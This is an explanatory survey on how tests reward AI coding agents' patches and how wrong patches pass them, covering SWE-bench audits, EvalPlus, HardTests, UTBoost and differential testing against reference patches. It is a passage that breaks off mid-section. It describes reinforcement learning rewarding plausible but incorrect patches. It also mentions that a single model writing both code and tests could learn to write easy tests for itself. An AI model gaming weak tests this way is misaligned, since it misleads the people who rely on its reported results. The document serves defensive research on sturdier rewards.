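# Extra tests and comparison with a reference patch as checks on rewards for AI-written code

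## How a code patch earns its reward, and how a wrong patch can pass

AI coding agents are language models that can read a software project, edit its files and run commands to fix a bug or add a feature. Researchers and companies often train and score these agents on real bugs from open-source projects, and accept a fix if it passes automatic tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and checks the output. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong fix can pass them all, and training then reinforces it. Software-testing research offers two remedies. One is to generate more tests automatically. The other is to run the agent's fix and the developers' fix on the same inputs and see where they behave differently.

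### From a bug report to a reward

On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs and request features in *issues*. A developer who resolves an issue submits a *pull request*, a set of changes to the code that often includes new tests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these issues and pull requests into tasks for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the developer's change, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

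A task of this kind has four parts. The repository snapshot is the project's code as it stood before the fix. The issue text describes the problem. The reference patch is the developer's fix, which papers also call the gold patch or oracle patch. A patch is a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The issue tests came with the developer's fix and determine the reward. They include fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass on the old code and must keep passing. The agent receives the snapshot and the issue text and submits a candidate patch.

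There are often few tests for the new behavior. In SWE-bench, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average reference patch changes 33 of them across three functions. Most tasks (60%) have only one fail-to-pass test to check everything the issue asks for. A median of 51 further tests check that older behavior still works.

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts at each task. Each complete attempt, or rollout, receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make better-rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward for a patch is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses this rule, with a correction for attempts that run out of time or steps. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the rule a standard recipe but criticize it as sparse, because a patch that passes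 all tests but one earns no more than a patch that passes none. The natural alternative is to reward the share of tests passed, which gives partly right patches some credit, but a wrong patch that passes every test gets the full reward under both rules.

### What the admission check leaves open

A task is admitted to SWE-bench by running its tests before and after the developer's change, and later training collections have adopted this check. It compares only two programs, the old code, which must fail, and the reference patch, which must pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this proves only that the reward is attainable. It does not show that only correct patches pass, or that all correct patches do.

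A candidate patch is *correct* if it resolves the problem described in the issue and breaks no existing behavior. It is *plausible* if it passes the issue tests, whether or not it is correct. A *false positive* is an incorrect patch that passes the tests, and a *false negative* is a correct patch that fails them.

It would be unfair to blame developers for tests that let wrong patches pass. The web framework Django, one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, asks contributors to include a regression test with every good fix, both to validate the corrected behavior and "to prevent the problem from arising again". Whoever writes that test already has the fix and knows what was wrong with the old code. The test only has to exclude that one wrong program, by failing if somebody later brings the old mistake back. Other wrong fixes to the same function hardly matter, because the developer has already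 chosen a good one and a colleague will normally review it before it is merged.

An agent in training, by contrast, produces several new wrong programs per task, and only the tests can keep those programs from being rewarded. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) made a similar argument about an earlier generation of tools. A weak test suite may be good enough for human developers, who understand the application and want their patch to be right, but not for a program that searches for anything that passes.

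### A toy example

Suppose a function shortens text to a given number of characters and adds three dots to show that some was cut. A user files an issue because `shorten("cat", 10)` returns `"cat..."` even though nothing was cut.

```python
# old code
def shorten(text, limit):
    return text[:limit] + "..."

# reference patch
def shorten(text, limit):
    if len(text) <= limit:
        return text
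    return text[:limit] + "..."

# candidate patch
def shorten(text, limit):
    if len(text) < limit:
        return text
    return text[:limit] + "..."

# issue tests
assert shorten("cat", 10) == "cat"              # fail-to-pass
assert shorten("caterpillar", 3) == "cat..."    # pass-to-pass
```

The candidate differs from the reference by one character, with `<` in place of `<=`. It passes both tests and earns a reward of 1, but it wrongly adds dots to a text that exactly fills the limit.

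| Call | Old code | Reference patch | Candidate patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shorten("cat", 10)` | `"cat..."` | `"cat"` | `"cat"` |
| `shorten("caterpillar", 3)` | `"cat..."` | `"cat..."` | `"cat..."` |
| `shorten("cat", 3)` | `"cat..."` | `"cat"` | `"cat..."` |

The third call is the added input that exposes the error. The two original tests together run every line of the candidate, so a coverage report (a list of the lines that the tests reached) would show no gap.

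A small change to the example produces a false negative. Suppose the developer had moved the comparison into a helper function called `_fits`, and the issue test called `_fits("cat", 10)` directly. The old code fails this test, the reference patch passes it, and the task enters the collection. Every other correct fix fails unless it happens to contain a helper with the same name. The old code fails only because it has no `_fits`, so its failure is no evidence that the test detects the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds such tasks automatically, found real cases of this pattern and judged them unfit for benchmarks because they can make models look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues describe a test from the data-versioning tool DVC that relies on a private method and a private flag that the issue never mentions. Such a test can be reasonable for the project's own maintenance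 and still be a bad basis for a reward. *SWE-ABS* (2026) rightly describes passing developer tests as insufficient for correctness, but it also calls it necessary, and these examples show that a correct patch can fail them.

### Where the expected output comes from

Someone who wants to add the third call as a test needs to know both the input and the right output, `"cat"`. Whatever decides the right output for a given input is a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. It reports that researchers have worked on generating inputs for nearly four decades with much success, but have given far less attention to how to check the results.

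They also give two properties that are useful here. Let G be an ideal oracle that is always right, and D the oracle at hand. D is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable to G, and complete if it accepts everything that G accepts:

- sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)
- complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

In the survey, *a* is a sequence of inputs and observed responses. If we instead let *a* be a whole patch and D be the issue tests, a false positive (a wrong patch that passes) is a failure of soundness, and a false negative (a correct patch that fails) is a failure of completeness. Barr and colleagues say that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, so we should expect a method that tightens the tests to risk rejecting some correct patches.

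*A Snowballing Literature Study on Test Amplification* (Danglot, Vera-Perez and colleagues, 2017) defines *test amplification* as the automatic transformation of a manually written test suite to improve a specific, measurable property, such as the share of the code that the tests reach. Unlike ordinary test generation, which starts from the program or a formal specification, amplification starts from tests that people wrote and so draws on what they knew about interesting inputs. The survey divides the literature into four kinds of work: adding variants of existing tests, writing new tests aimed at a particular change in the code, altering how existing tests execute, and modifying existing tests. The second kind is closest to judging a patch. Work on AI-written code uses the term a little more loosely, for any automatic extension of a suite with new inputs, tests or assertions.

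For the toy function, an amplification tool can easily take `shorten("cat", 10)`, vary the number, and produce a dozen new calls, including `shorten("cat", 3)`, but it has no expected output for any of them. Danglot and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of the field, since new inputs are easy to generate but oracles for them are sometimes hard to add. The tool can still check for crashes, because a program should never crash, but the wrong candidate here does not crash on any of these calls. A person could work out the expected outputs from the issue text, but that is slow, and a language model doing the same job may misread the issue.

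*Differential testing* compares a program's output with that of a second program, so nobody has to work out the correct answer beforehand. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A generator produced random C programs, and several compilers processed each one. If one result differed from the others, or one compiler crashed or never finished, a person reviewed the test as a possible bug. One compiler, for example, crashed on the constant `1E1000`. McKeeman presented the method as a way to trade computer time for human effort. Most tests show no difference, but a machine can run millions, and the few that do provide a steady supply of bugs.

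The procedure is even simpler with a reference patch. A tool generates inputs, runs the candidate and the reference on each, and compares the outputs. For `shorten("cat", 3)`, the reference returns `"cat"` and the candidate returns `"cat..."`. The tool can then store the reference's output as the expected one, creating a permanent *differentiating test*, which passes under one patch and fails under the other. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applies this idea to patches for whole repositories.

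Comparison with a reference patch assumes that the reference is right, whereas McKeeman's compilers were peers, and a disagreement between them did not settle which was wrong. This assumption makes the verdict automatic, but it also turns every accident of the developer's code into a requirement. For example, the reference returns `"ca..."` for `shorten("cat", -1)` because of the way Python cuts strings. A candidate that handles all sensible limits correctly but raises an error on a negative one would differ from the reference, even though nobody reading the issue would call it incorrect.

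McKeeman faced the same problem, because the C standard leaves the result of some constructs open and two correct compilers may therefore disagree. He regenerated each differing program with a check built into every arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if the program violated the standard. A GitHub issue has no such standard to check against. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, conclude that a discrepancy is strong evidence when the task allows the input and the expected behavior follows from the requirement. If either is in doubt, the discrepancy is a reason to look more closely.

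### How program repair met the problem first

Researchers built programs that repair other programs well before language models could write code. The best known, GenProg, deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program until all tests passed. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi and colleagues examined the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 were plausible, mainly because many acceptance scripts checked little more than whether the program exited without an error code. Five patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 defects.

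Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically only one test exercised the faulty feature, so a patch that removed the feature passed every test. In the image library libtiff, for example, the patches removed a faulty check against integer overflow, which reopened a known security hole.

Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. The better tests eliminated the false successes, but GenProg still found no correct patches, probably because its search space held hardly any or because its search could not find them. The experiment shows that a stricter test helps only a system that can sometimes pass it. A current language model can write correct patches for many issues, so it may not have the same outcome.

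In the same year Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, held some tests back, a method borrowed from machine learning. They used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, all written by students in a first programming course. Each program had one test suite written by the instructor and a second, independent suite that a tool had generated from a reference solution. The repair tools saw only the instructor's suite. Their patches passed all of it by construction, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out suite. Patches overfitted less when the visible suite covered more. The students overfitted about as badly as the tools.

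They also found that patches generalized much worse when the suites were swapped, with the tools working from the generated tests and the patches checked against the instructor's tests. The programs were only 13 to 24 lines long and the tools are long out of date, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, anyone who wants to generate tests by machine should take the result as a warning, because having more tests evidently did not make up for lacking tests that someone had derived from the requirements.

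In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) also found this problem in patches written by a language model. They examined 251 patches that SWE-agent, an agent running on GPT-4, had written for SWE-bench and that passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests: 32 of these patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from the reference. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments gave away the solution. They accepted the remaining 91 patches as correct, including 15 that they thought were more thorough than the developer's own fix.

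In the paper's abstract, the agent's success rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%, but a later passage gives 5.49%. The lower figure is the 91 correct patches as a share of all 2,294 tasks. The higher one matches the share left after subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the 286 that the benchmark originally marked as resolved. Both figures also exclude patches with leaked solutions, which are not a fault of the tests. Removing only the 78 weak-test cases from the 251 patches would leave a success rate of about 7.5%.

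Human screening had not solved the problem either. Hired developers had screened SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, to remove unclear issues and overly specific tests. Of the same agent's 112 passing patches on this subset, Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 incorrect or incomplete. The screening of tests mostly targeted those that reject valid solutions, and a test without that fault can still let wrong patches through.

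Some of the 78 labels are open to doubt. A fix in an unexpected file can still be correct, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which some patches judged correct changed different places than the developer had. One of the published examples is also doubtful. Aleithan and colleagues fault the agent's patch to a Django class that stores its items as dictionary keys, because it reverses only the keys while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. In Python, iterating over a dictionary in reverse yields its keys, so the difference as described would not change the output. An input for which the two patches produced different outputs would have settled the question. Zhang and colleagues do require such an input, counting a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judge it wrong and an executed script confirms it. They still count as wrong 26.1% of the distinct passing patches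 that a small model wrote for their audited training tasks.

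## Generating test inputs for single functions and contest programs

An input that exposes a wrong program is easiest to find when the program is a single function with simple arguments. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 such tasks, in which a language model writes a Python function from its header and a short description. Each task has a reference solution and an average of 9.6 tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presented EvalPlus, a tool that generates many more inputs for each task and runs the reference solution on them to get the expected outputs.

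### How EvalPlus generates inputs

EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing inputs, and asks for more difficult ones. Three different prompts yield about 30 seed inputs per task. A language model can write inputs that meet conditions random data almost never meets, such as a string being a palindrome. But using it to write hundreds of inputs per task would be too slow and expensive, so a conventional program generates the rest. The program picks a random input from the pool of seed inputs, makes a small change that suits its data type, and adds the result to the pool if it is valid. Liu and colleagues call this *type-aware mutation* and used it to produce 1,000 more inputs per task.

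The rules increase or decrease an integer by one. They remove an item from a list, repeat one, or add a mutated copy of one, and they change strings in much the same way. The program applies the rules recursively to nested data. It also keeps fragments of earlier inputs and reuses them in new ones.

One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer amounted to this:

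```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body is right, but the second turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets do not preserve order. The answer still passed HumanEval's tests, because the numbers in them happen to come out sorted. Suppose the pool contains `common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])`, one of the original inputs. Three mutations of it could be:

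| Mutation | New call | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 3 in the first list | `common([5, 3, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| Raise the 3 in the second list by one | `common([5, 3, 2, 8], [4, 2])` | `[2]` | `[2]` |
| Reuse the 8 in the second list | `common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 8])` | `[2, 3, 8]` | `[8, 2, 3]` |

Only the last call exposes the error. Most mutants, like the first two, expose no error, so the method relies on generating many of them.

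Some mutants are illegal inputs, such as a negative limit for the toy function `shorten`, and two correct programs may handle them differently. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote *contracts* by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a condition on the input, such as `assert limit >= 0` for `shorten`, and EvalPlus discards every input that violates it.

EvalPlus then runs the candidate and the reference on every remaining input. The outputs must match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ slightly. The candidate may take up to four times as long as the reference, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many as the original.

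### Shrinking the suite

Most of these tests repeat each other's work. To select a smaller set, Liu and colleagues listed requirements that the tests should meet. Let T be the full suite and R the list of requirements. The reduced suite T′ must satisfy

- for every r in R: if some test in T meets r, then some test in T′ meets r.

Finding the smallest such T′ is the *set cover* problem, which is hard to solve exactly. A greedy algorithm comes close by repeatedly picking the test that meets the most remaining requirements.

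EvalPlus uses three kinds of requirement. One is to reach each branch of the reference solution, another is to kill each *mutant*, and the third is to kill each *model sample*. A test kills a program if the program fails it. A mutant is a copy of the reference with one deliberate error, such as `<` for `<=`, and a model sample is a wrong program that a language model wrote for the task.

In the case of `shorten`, suppose there are four tests, two mutants of the comparison `<=`, and one model sample that crashes on empty text:

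| Test | Branch: text fits | Branch: text is too long | Mutant `<` | Mutant `>=` | Model sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shorten("cat", 10)` | yes | | | yes | |
| `shorten("caterpillar", 3)` | | yes | | yes | |
| `shorten("cat", 3)` | yes | | yes | | |
| `shorten("", 0)` | yes | | yes | | yes |

The greedy algorithm takes `shorten("", 0)` first because it meets three requirements. The two that remain are the branch for long texts and the mutant `>=`, and `shorten("caterpillar", 3)` meets both. The other two tests are unnecessary. If branches were the only requirement, the algorithm could equally have kept the first two tests, which miss the `<` error.

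The same weakness showed up on HumanEval. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the tasks by the original tests and 76.2% by the full HumanEval+. Its score was 86.0% on a suite that preserved only branch coverage, 82.9% on one that preserved only the killed mutants, and 78.7% on one that preserved only the killed samples. A suite that met all three requirements gave 78.0%, with 16 tests per task instead of 764. The 16 include the original tests, so six or seven well-chosen additions per task produced most of the drop in score that 750 additions did. Liu and colleagues excluded each model's own wrong programs when building the suite used to judge it, so the result also suggests that different models make similar mistakes.

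### What the extra tests changed

Liu and colleagues evaluated 26 models, and nearly all of them scored lower with the extra tests. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The headline reductions of up to 28.9% are relative to the old score, and the largest is for models given 100 attempts at each task.

The paper also reports that the better tests corrected the ranking of models. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on the old tests but overtook it on the new ones, scoring 64.6% and 67.1%. This evidence is thin, because WizardCoder led by only two tasks out of 164, with a single deterministic attempt per task. With random sampling, ChatGPT's average success rate on HumanEval+ was 62.5% and WizardCoder's was 54.5%. Phind-CodeLlama, also with random sampling, was already ahead of ChatGPT on the old tests.

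The most useful finding for anyone who compares programs with a reference may be that the references were often wrong. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions, compared the new ones with the old, and found 18 defects, which affect 11% of the tasks. Ten were logic errors, five were unhandled special cases, and three made the program too slow. One reference for checking dates lacked a pair of brackets, so it rejected every 31st of the month, including 12-31-1999. None of the original tests caught this. A correct candidate fails against such a reference as soon as a generated input reaches the faulty case.

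We can no longer learn much about strong models from these benchmarks. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B further training and, in tests from March 2026, scored it on a combination of HumanEval, a similar benchmark called MBPP, and the EvalPlus extensions of both. It reached 89.0%, slightly above the 88.6% of OpenAI's much larger o1. On Aider-Polyglot, a harder benchmark, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 27.4% and o1 scored 61.7%.

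### Legal inputs for contest problems

Programming contests offer far more training material. A contest problem fully specifies the input format, its limits, and what counts as a correct output. Contest websites have many accepted solutions but mostly keep their tests secret, so anyone using the problems for reinforcement learning has to generate tests.

Mutation works badly for contest problems because a small random change can easily break a problem's input rules, for example by adding a cycle to a graph that must not have one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, examined 1.18 million tests that an earlier collection, CodeContests, had obtained by mutation, and found that only 67.1% obeyed their problem's rules.

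In the replacement by Wang and colleagues, one language-model agent reads the problem, thinks about likely mistakes, and writes a *generator*, a program that produces inputs of a requested size and type. It also writes about 20 commands for running the generator. A second agent writes a *validator*, which checks each input against the stated limits and reports what is wrong. The first agent revises its generator until every input passes. Running an accepted solution on these inputs gives the expected outputs. Roughly a quarter of the problems on the contest site Codeforces have several right answers. For these, a third agent writes a *checker*, which judges whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with a stored one. The remaining weakness is that the validator can overlook a condition in the problem statement, and Wang and colleagues have no automatic way to fix this.

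They measured the result on 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts, covering 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the old tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions, so even correct programs would rarely have earned a reward. The new tests accurately judge both correct and incorrect submissions on almost twice as many problems as the old ones. A version with only a quarter as many tests as the old collection still does so on over 80% more problems. Much of the improvement therefore came from no longer rejecting correct programs, and whether the test inputs were legal mattered more than how many there were.

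### Difficult inputs for contest problems

A legal input can still be too easy to expose a faulty program. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, describe a pipeline in which a language model writes ten small inputs directly and a program that generates large random ones. If the answers fall into categories, such as "Yes" and "No", the model writes a separate generator for each category, because random inputs might nearly always lead to "No", and a program that always prints "No" would then pass. Finally, the model proposes flawed solutions and writes generators that target their weaknesses.

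One of their examples shows why the last step matters. Given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row, a program must find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A model's program walked from every starting square, which gives the right answer but can take billions of steps. It was fast on random heights, because a walk soon meets a higher square and ends. The targeted generator produced a row that always descends, and the program ran out of time.

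To get the expected outputs, the pipeline runs up to eight human-written solutions and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. He and colleagues tried it on 32,500 problems, and it produced tests for 26,600 of them. In 6.6% of the attempts, all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong.

He and colleagues report *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. One of their points of comparison is TACO, a collection whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The figures are percentages (precision / recall), averaged over four levels of difficulty:

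| Tests | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 / 79.0 | 87.8 / 75.4 | 81.5 / 80.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 / 86.0 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 77.9 / 86.3 |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4 / 92.3 | 80.9 / 97.7 | 62.7 / 94.2 |
| HardTests, with random and category generators | 64.7 / 92.0 | 91.2 / 96.9 | 76.8 / 93.2 |
| HardTests, complete | 79.2 / 91.7 | 93.2 / 96.5 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

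The generators raise precision a lot and barely lower recall. But for programs written by people, HardTests is slightly less precise than TACO. He and colleagues point out that 30% of the wrong model-written programs were too slow, compared with 15% of the wrong human ones, and large inputs are especially good at catching slow programs. Their sampling may also exaggerate the differences. To save effort on Codeforces, they obtained official verdicts for half of the model-written programs on which the test sets disagreed, but for only 5% of those on problems where the test sets agreed. They didn't need to sample on AtCoder, another contest site, because they had the official tests. Precision for the 7B model's programs there was still 85.2% with HardTests and 71.1% with TACO.

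Precision also depends on how many of the programs are correct. On the hardest problems it was only 55.9% for the 7B model's programs, so almost half of the accepted programs were wrong. This can happen even with good tests. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts, and the tests accept 95% of its correct programs and 4% of its wrong ones. On average, they accept 4.75 correct programs and 3.8 wrong ones. Early in training, weak models often work on hard problems, so even a few false positives can make up a large part of the reward.

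He and colleagues also tried making tests without human solutions. They had a language model write a slow but simple program that tries every possibility, and used its outputs on small inputs as the expected outputs. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of the correct ones. When a model wrote inputs and outputs together, the rates were 32.5% and 2.6%.

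### Evolving tests against wrong programs

Ruan and colleagues work from programs that models have actually written, rather than from imagined flawed solutions as in He and colleagues' pipeline. They first have a language model rewrite each contest problem into a harder one with about 20 tests. Eight open models then write eight solutions each, and the researchers record in a table which of the 64 programs pass which tests.

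A language model writes new tests in response to two kinds of prompt. In one, it sees the two most successful programs and three that differ strongly in which tests they pass, and must write tests for cases the suite does not yet cover. In the other, it sees five programs that the current tests can barely tell apart, and must write tests that at least one of them passes and at least one fails. A filter then removes tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, which are probably wrong, and some of the tests that give identical results. After three rounds, the average problem had 35 tests instead of 11, and the share of programs that passed every test had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%.

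Faulty tests would also lower the pass rate, so that drop does not show that the tests improved, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure how often their tests misjudge a program. Such errors are a concern because the original reference solution no longer fits a rewritten problem and the expected outputs come from a language model. The 10% rule, which is a vote among programs, discards a valid test if six or fewer of the 64 programs get it right, and it keeps a wrong one if enough programs make the same mistake.

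Other systems use this adversarial setup during training. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model writes code while a second writes tests and earns more reward when the code fails them. Using separate models is safer because a single model in both roles could learn to write easy tests for its own code. *ACE* (2026) does use a single model for both. It drops tests that every candidate program fails, since most of these turned out to have invalid inputs.

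### Results in reinforcement learning

All three groups trained models with their tests and found mostly modest gains. Wang and colleagues trained a 32B model on the problems with their most accurate tests and compared it with one trained on the original CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the success rate rose from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones, and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. Because the old tests also rejected so many correct programs, we cannot determine from this comparison how much of the gain came from catching more wrong ones.

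He et al. ran a cleaner experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, called HardTests, and evaluated it on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench. Before training, the model solved 38.5% on a single attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with HardTests raised it to 39.4%. With ten attempts per problem, the difference was larger, at 57.1% with TACO and 64.8% with HardTests. With so few problems and one training run per test set, the single-attempt difference could easily be chance. The ten-attempt result is more convincing, but it also needs repeating.

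Ruan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's average score across several coding benchmarks rose from 44.8 to 46.6 after training with the initial tests, and to 49.0 with the tests from the third round. The later rounds also contained more problems (21,642 instead of 18,803), which may explain part of the last 2.4-point gain.

### Why repositories are harder

These methods need inputs that a program can write down. A contest program reads and prints text, and EvalPlus has mutation rules for numbers, strings, lists and other basic Python types. A function in a web framework may instead take a request object that makes sense only with a configured application and a database behind it. No rule like "add one" applies to such an object, and a random change will usually produce a state that could never occur. He and colleagues leave real-world programs that depend on stored state to future work.

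It is also obvious where to test a contest entry, since there is only one program to run. In a project with hundreds of thousands of lines, a bug may show up only through a particular sequence of calls, and a new test has to import the right modules and set up the right objects. UTBoost, a tool that adds tests to SWE-bench tasks, uses a language model to work out where a test should go and what it needs.

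The hardest difference to remove is that an issue leaves much of the behavior open. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, make explicit an assumption that works well for small functions: if two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Let E be the probability that a generated program is wrong on a random input, and I the probability that two independently generated programs disagree on it. Whenever they disagree, the first or the second is wrong, and each of these events has probability E, so

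- I ≤ 2E.

Disagreement therefore proves an error, even without a reference solution. On HumanEval and MBPP, disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false alarms.

The proof requires exactly one right output for every input. Contest problems with several right answers don't meet this requirement, but their statements define which answers are valid, so an agent can write a checker. A GitHub issue rarely gives enough information to write one. For example, if someone files an issue requesting a clearer error message but doesn't specify the wording, two correct patches can print different messages.

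## Adding tests to a repository issue

Large projects already have extensive test suites, so the easiest way to catch more wrong patches is to make full use of them. SWE-bench's scoring program instead ran only some of the developers' tests and misread part of the results.

### The tests that SWE-bench left out

SWE-bench scores a patch by running only the test files that the developer's fix changed, so all the pass-to-pass tests come from those files. These files are the most likely to matter for the issue, but a patch can also break code that is tested in other files.

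*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* measured how often this happens in all 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The study ran every test file in the project on each patch and on the reference patch, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed at least one test that the reference passed. It ran each such test 20 more times on the reference to discard flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. It also ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as spaces at the end of a line.

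| Agent | Passing patches | Wrong by the full suite | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

One of these cases concerned Django's older format for session data, which Django should use under a certain setting. CodeStory's patch passed the issue tests but failed an existing test of `_legacy_decode`, the function that reads the older format, apparently because the patch encoded data in a way that the function could not decode. The failed test was in a file that the developer's fix did not change.

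This check needs no new inputs or expected outputs. It is fairer to the agent than a hidden test that calls a helper not mentioned in the issue, because the older tests are in the repository snapshot and the agent can run them before submitting. It could still reject a correct patch that reorganizes internal code and breaks a test written for the old structure. The researchers treated every failure that remained after their two filters as a real error. They recommend that benchmarks run all developer tests by default and exclude only those that do not test functionality.

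### Misread test logs

SWE-bench's scoring program saves the text that the tests print and searches it for the name and result of each test. Every project has its own parser for this job, with an average of 23 lines of code. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that these parsers often got the names wrong. Here is part of a log from a Django task:

```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
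Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The first line is the test's name, and the second is a developer's description of it, followed by the result. The parser looked for a line ending in "... ok" and took the text before that as the name, so it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362". In another Django task, the parser got 55 entries wrong in the list of pass-to-pass tests. Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that stores the preceding lines and searches back through them for something in the form of a test name.

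A wrong test name is harmless as long as the same wrong name appears in every run. But the old parser stores one result per name, so if two tests have the same description, the later result replaces the earlier one and a pass can hide a failure. Messages printed during a test can also cause parsing errors. A patch can't lose its reward for failing a test that isn't on the list.

The new parser changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of relatively self-contained bug fixes. Most of these corrections changed no verdicts, but 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite that had counted as passing now failed. Yu and colleagues rechecked only patches that had passed, so they would not have noticed if the old parser had also failed some correct patches.

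### How UTBoost writes a new test

Neither of these corrections helps if no developer ever wrote a test for the faulty behavior. UTBoost therefore has a component called UTGenerator, which uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write new ones. The model cannot read a whole project at once, so UTGenerator first narrows down where a test should go:

1. The model receives the issue text, the developers' tests for the issue, and a tree of all the file names in the project. It picks the three files that most likely need new tests.
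2. UTGenerator reduces these files to the headers of their classes and functions. From this outline, the model picks the relevant ones.
3. The model reads the full code of those functions and classes, and picks the lines where a new test would fit best.
4. UTGenerator cuts out these lines with ten more on either side. The model sees this excerpt together with the issue and the developers' tests, and writes new tests with whatever imports they need.

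For example, for a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the model first chose `test_svm.py` and other files, then the function `test_linearsvc_parameters` and the class `SVR`, and finally lines 693 to 717 of the test file. The new test checks that fitting a model to sparse data does not cause a division by zero.

The existing tests around the chosen lines give the model something to imitate, including the setup that a new test needs.

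UTGenerator repeats the last step 61 times for each task, taking one sample at temperature 0 and 20 each at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, so the first sample is close to the model's most likely answer and the others vary more. The samples at 0.9 and 0.99 exposed weak tests in some tasks where those at 0.8 had not.

None of these steps takes the reference patch as input, so the model has to work out the expected behavior from the issue and the existing tests. That makes it less likely to copy incidental details of the developer's code, but UTBoost needs a way to recognize tests based on a misreading of the issue.

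### Comparing the test results

UTBoost runs each new test on two versions of the project, one with the reference patch and one with a candidate patch that has already passed the issue tests. If the results differ, it marks the candidate as suspicious.

Yu and colleagues call this *intramorphic testing*, a term from Rigger and Su (2022), in *Intramorphic Testing*. In the original method, a developer changes one component of a program in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If someone reverses the comparison in a sorting function, for example, the output should come out in reverse order. Let P be the program, C one of its components, and C′ the changed component. The changed program is

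- P′ = P[C′/C],

which means P with C′ in place of C. The tester then checks whether P(I) and P′(I) have the expected relation for an input I. If they do not, at least one of the two programs has a bug.

UTBoost uses the special case in which both programs should give the same output. P is the project with the reference patch, P′ is the project with the candidate, and T is a set of tests. The requirement is

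- P(T) = P′(T).

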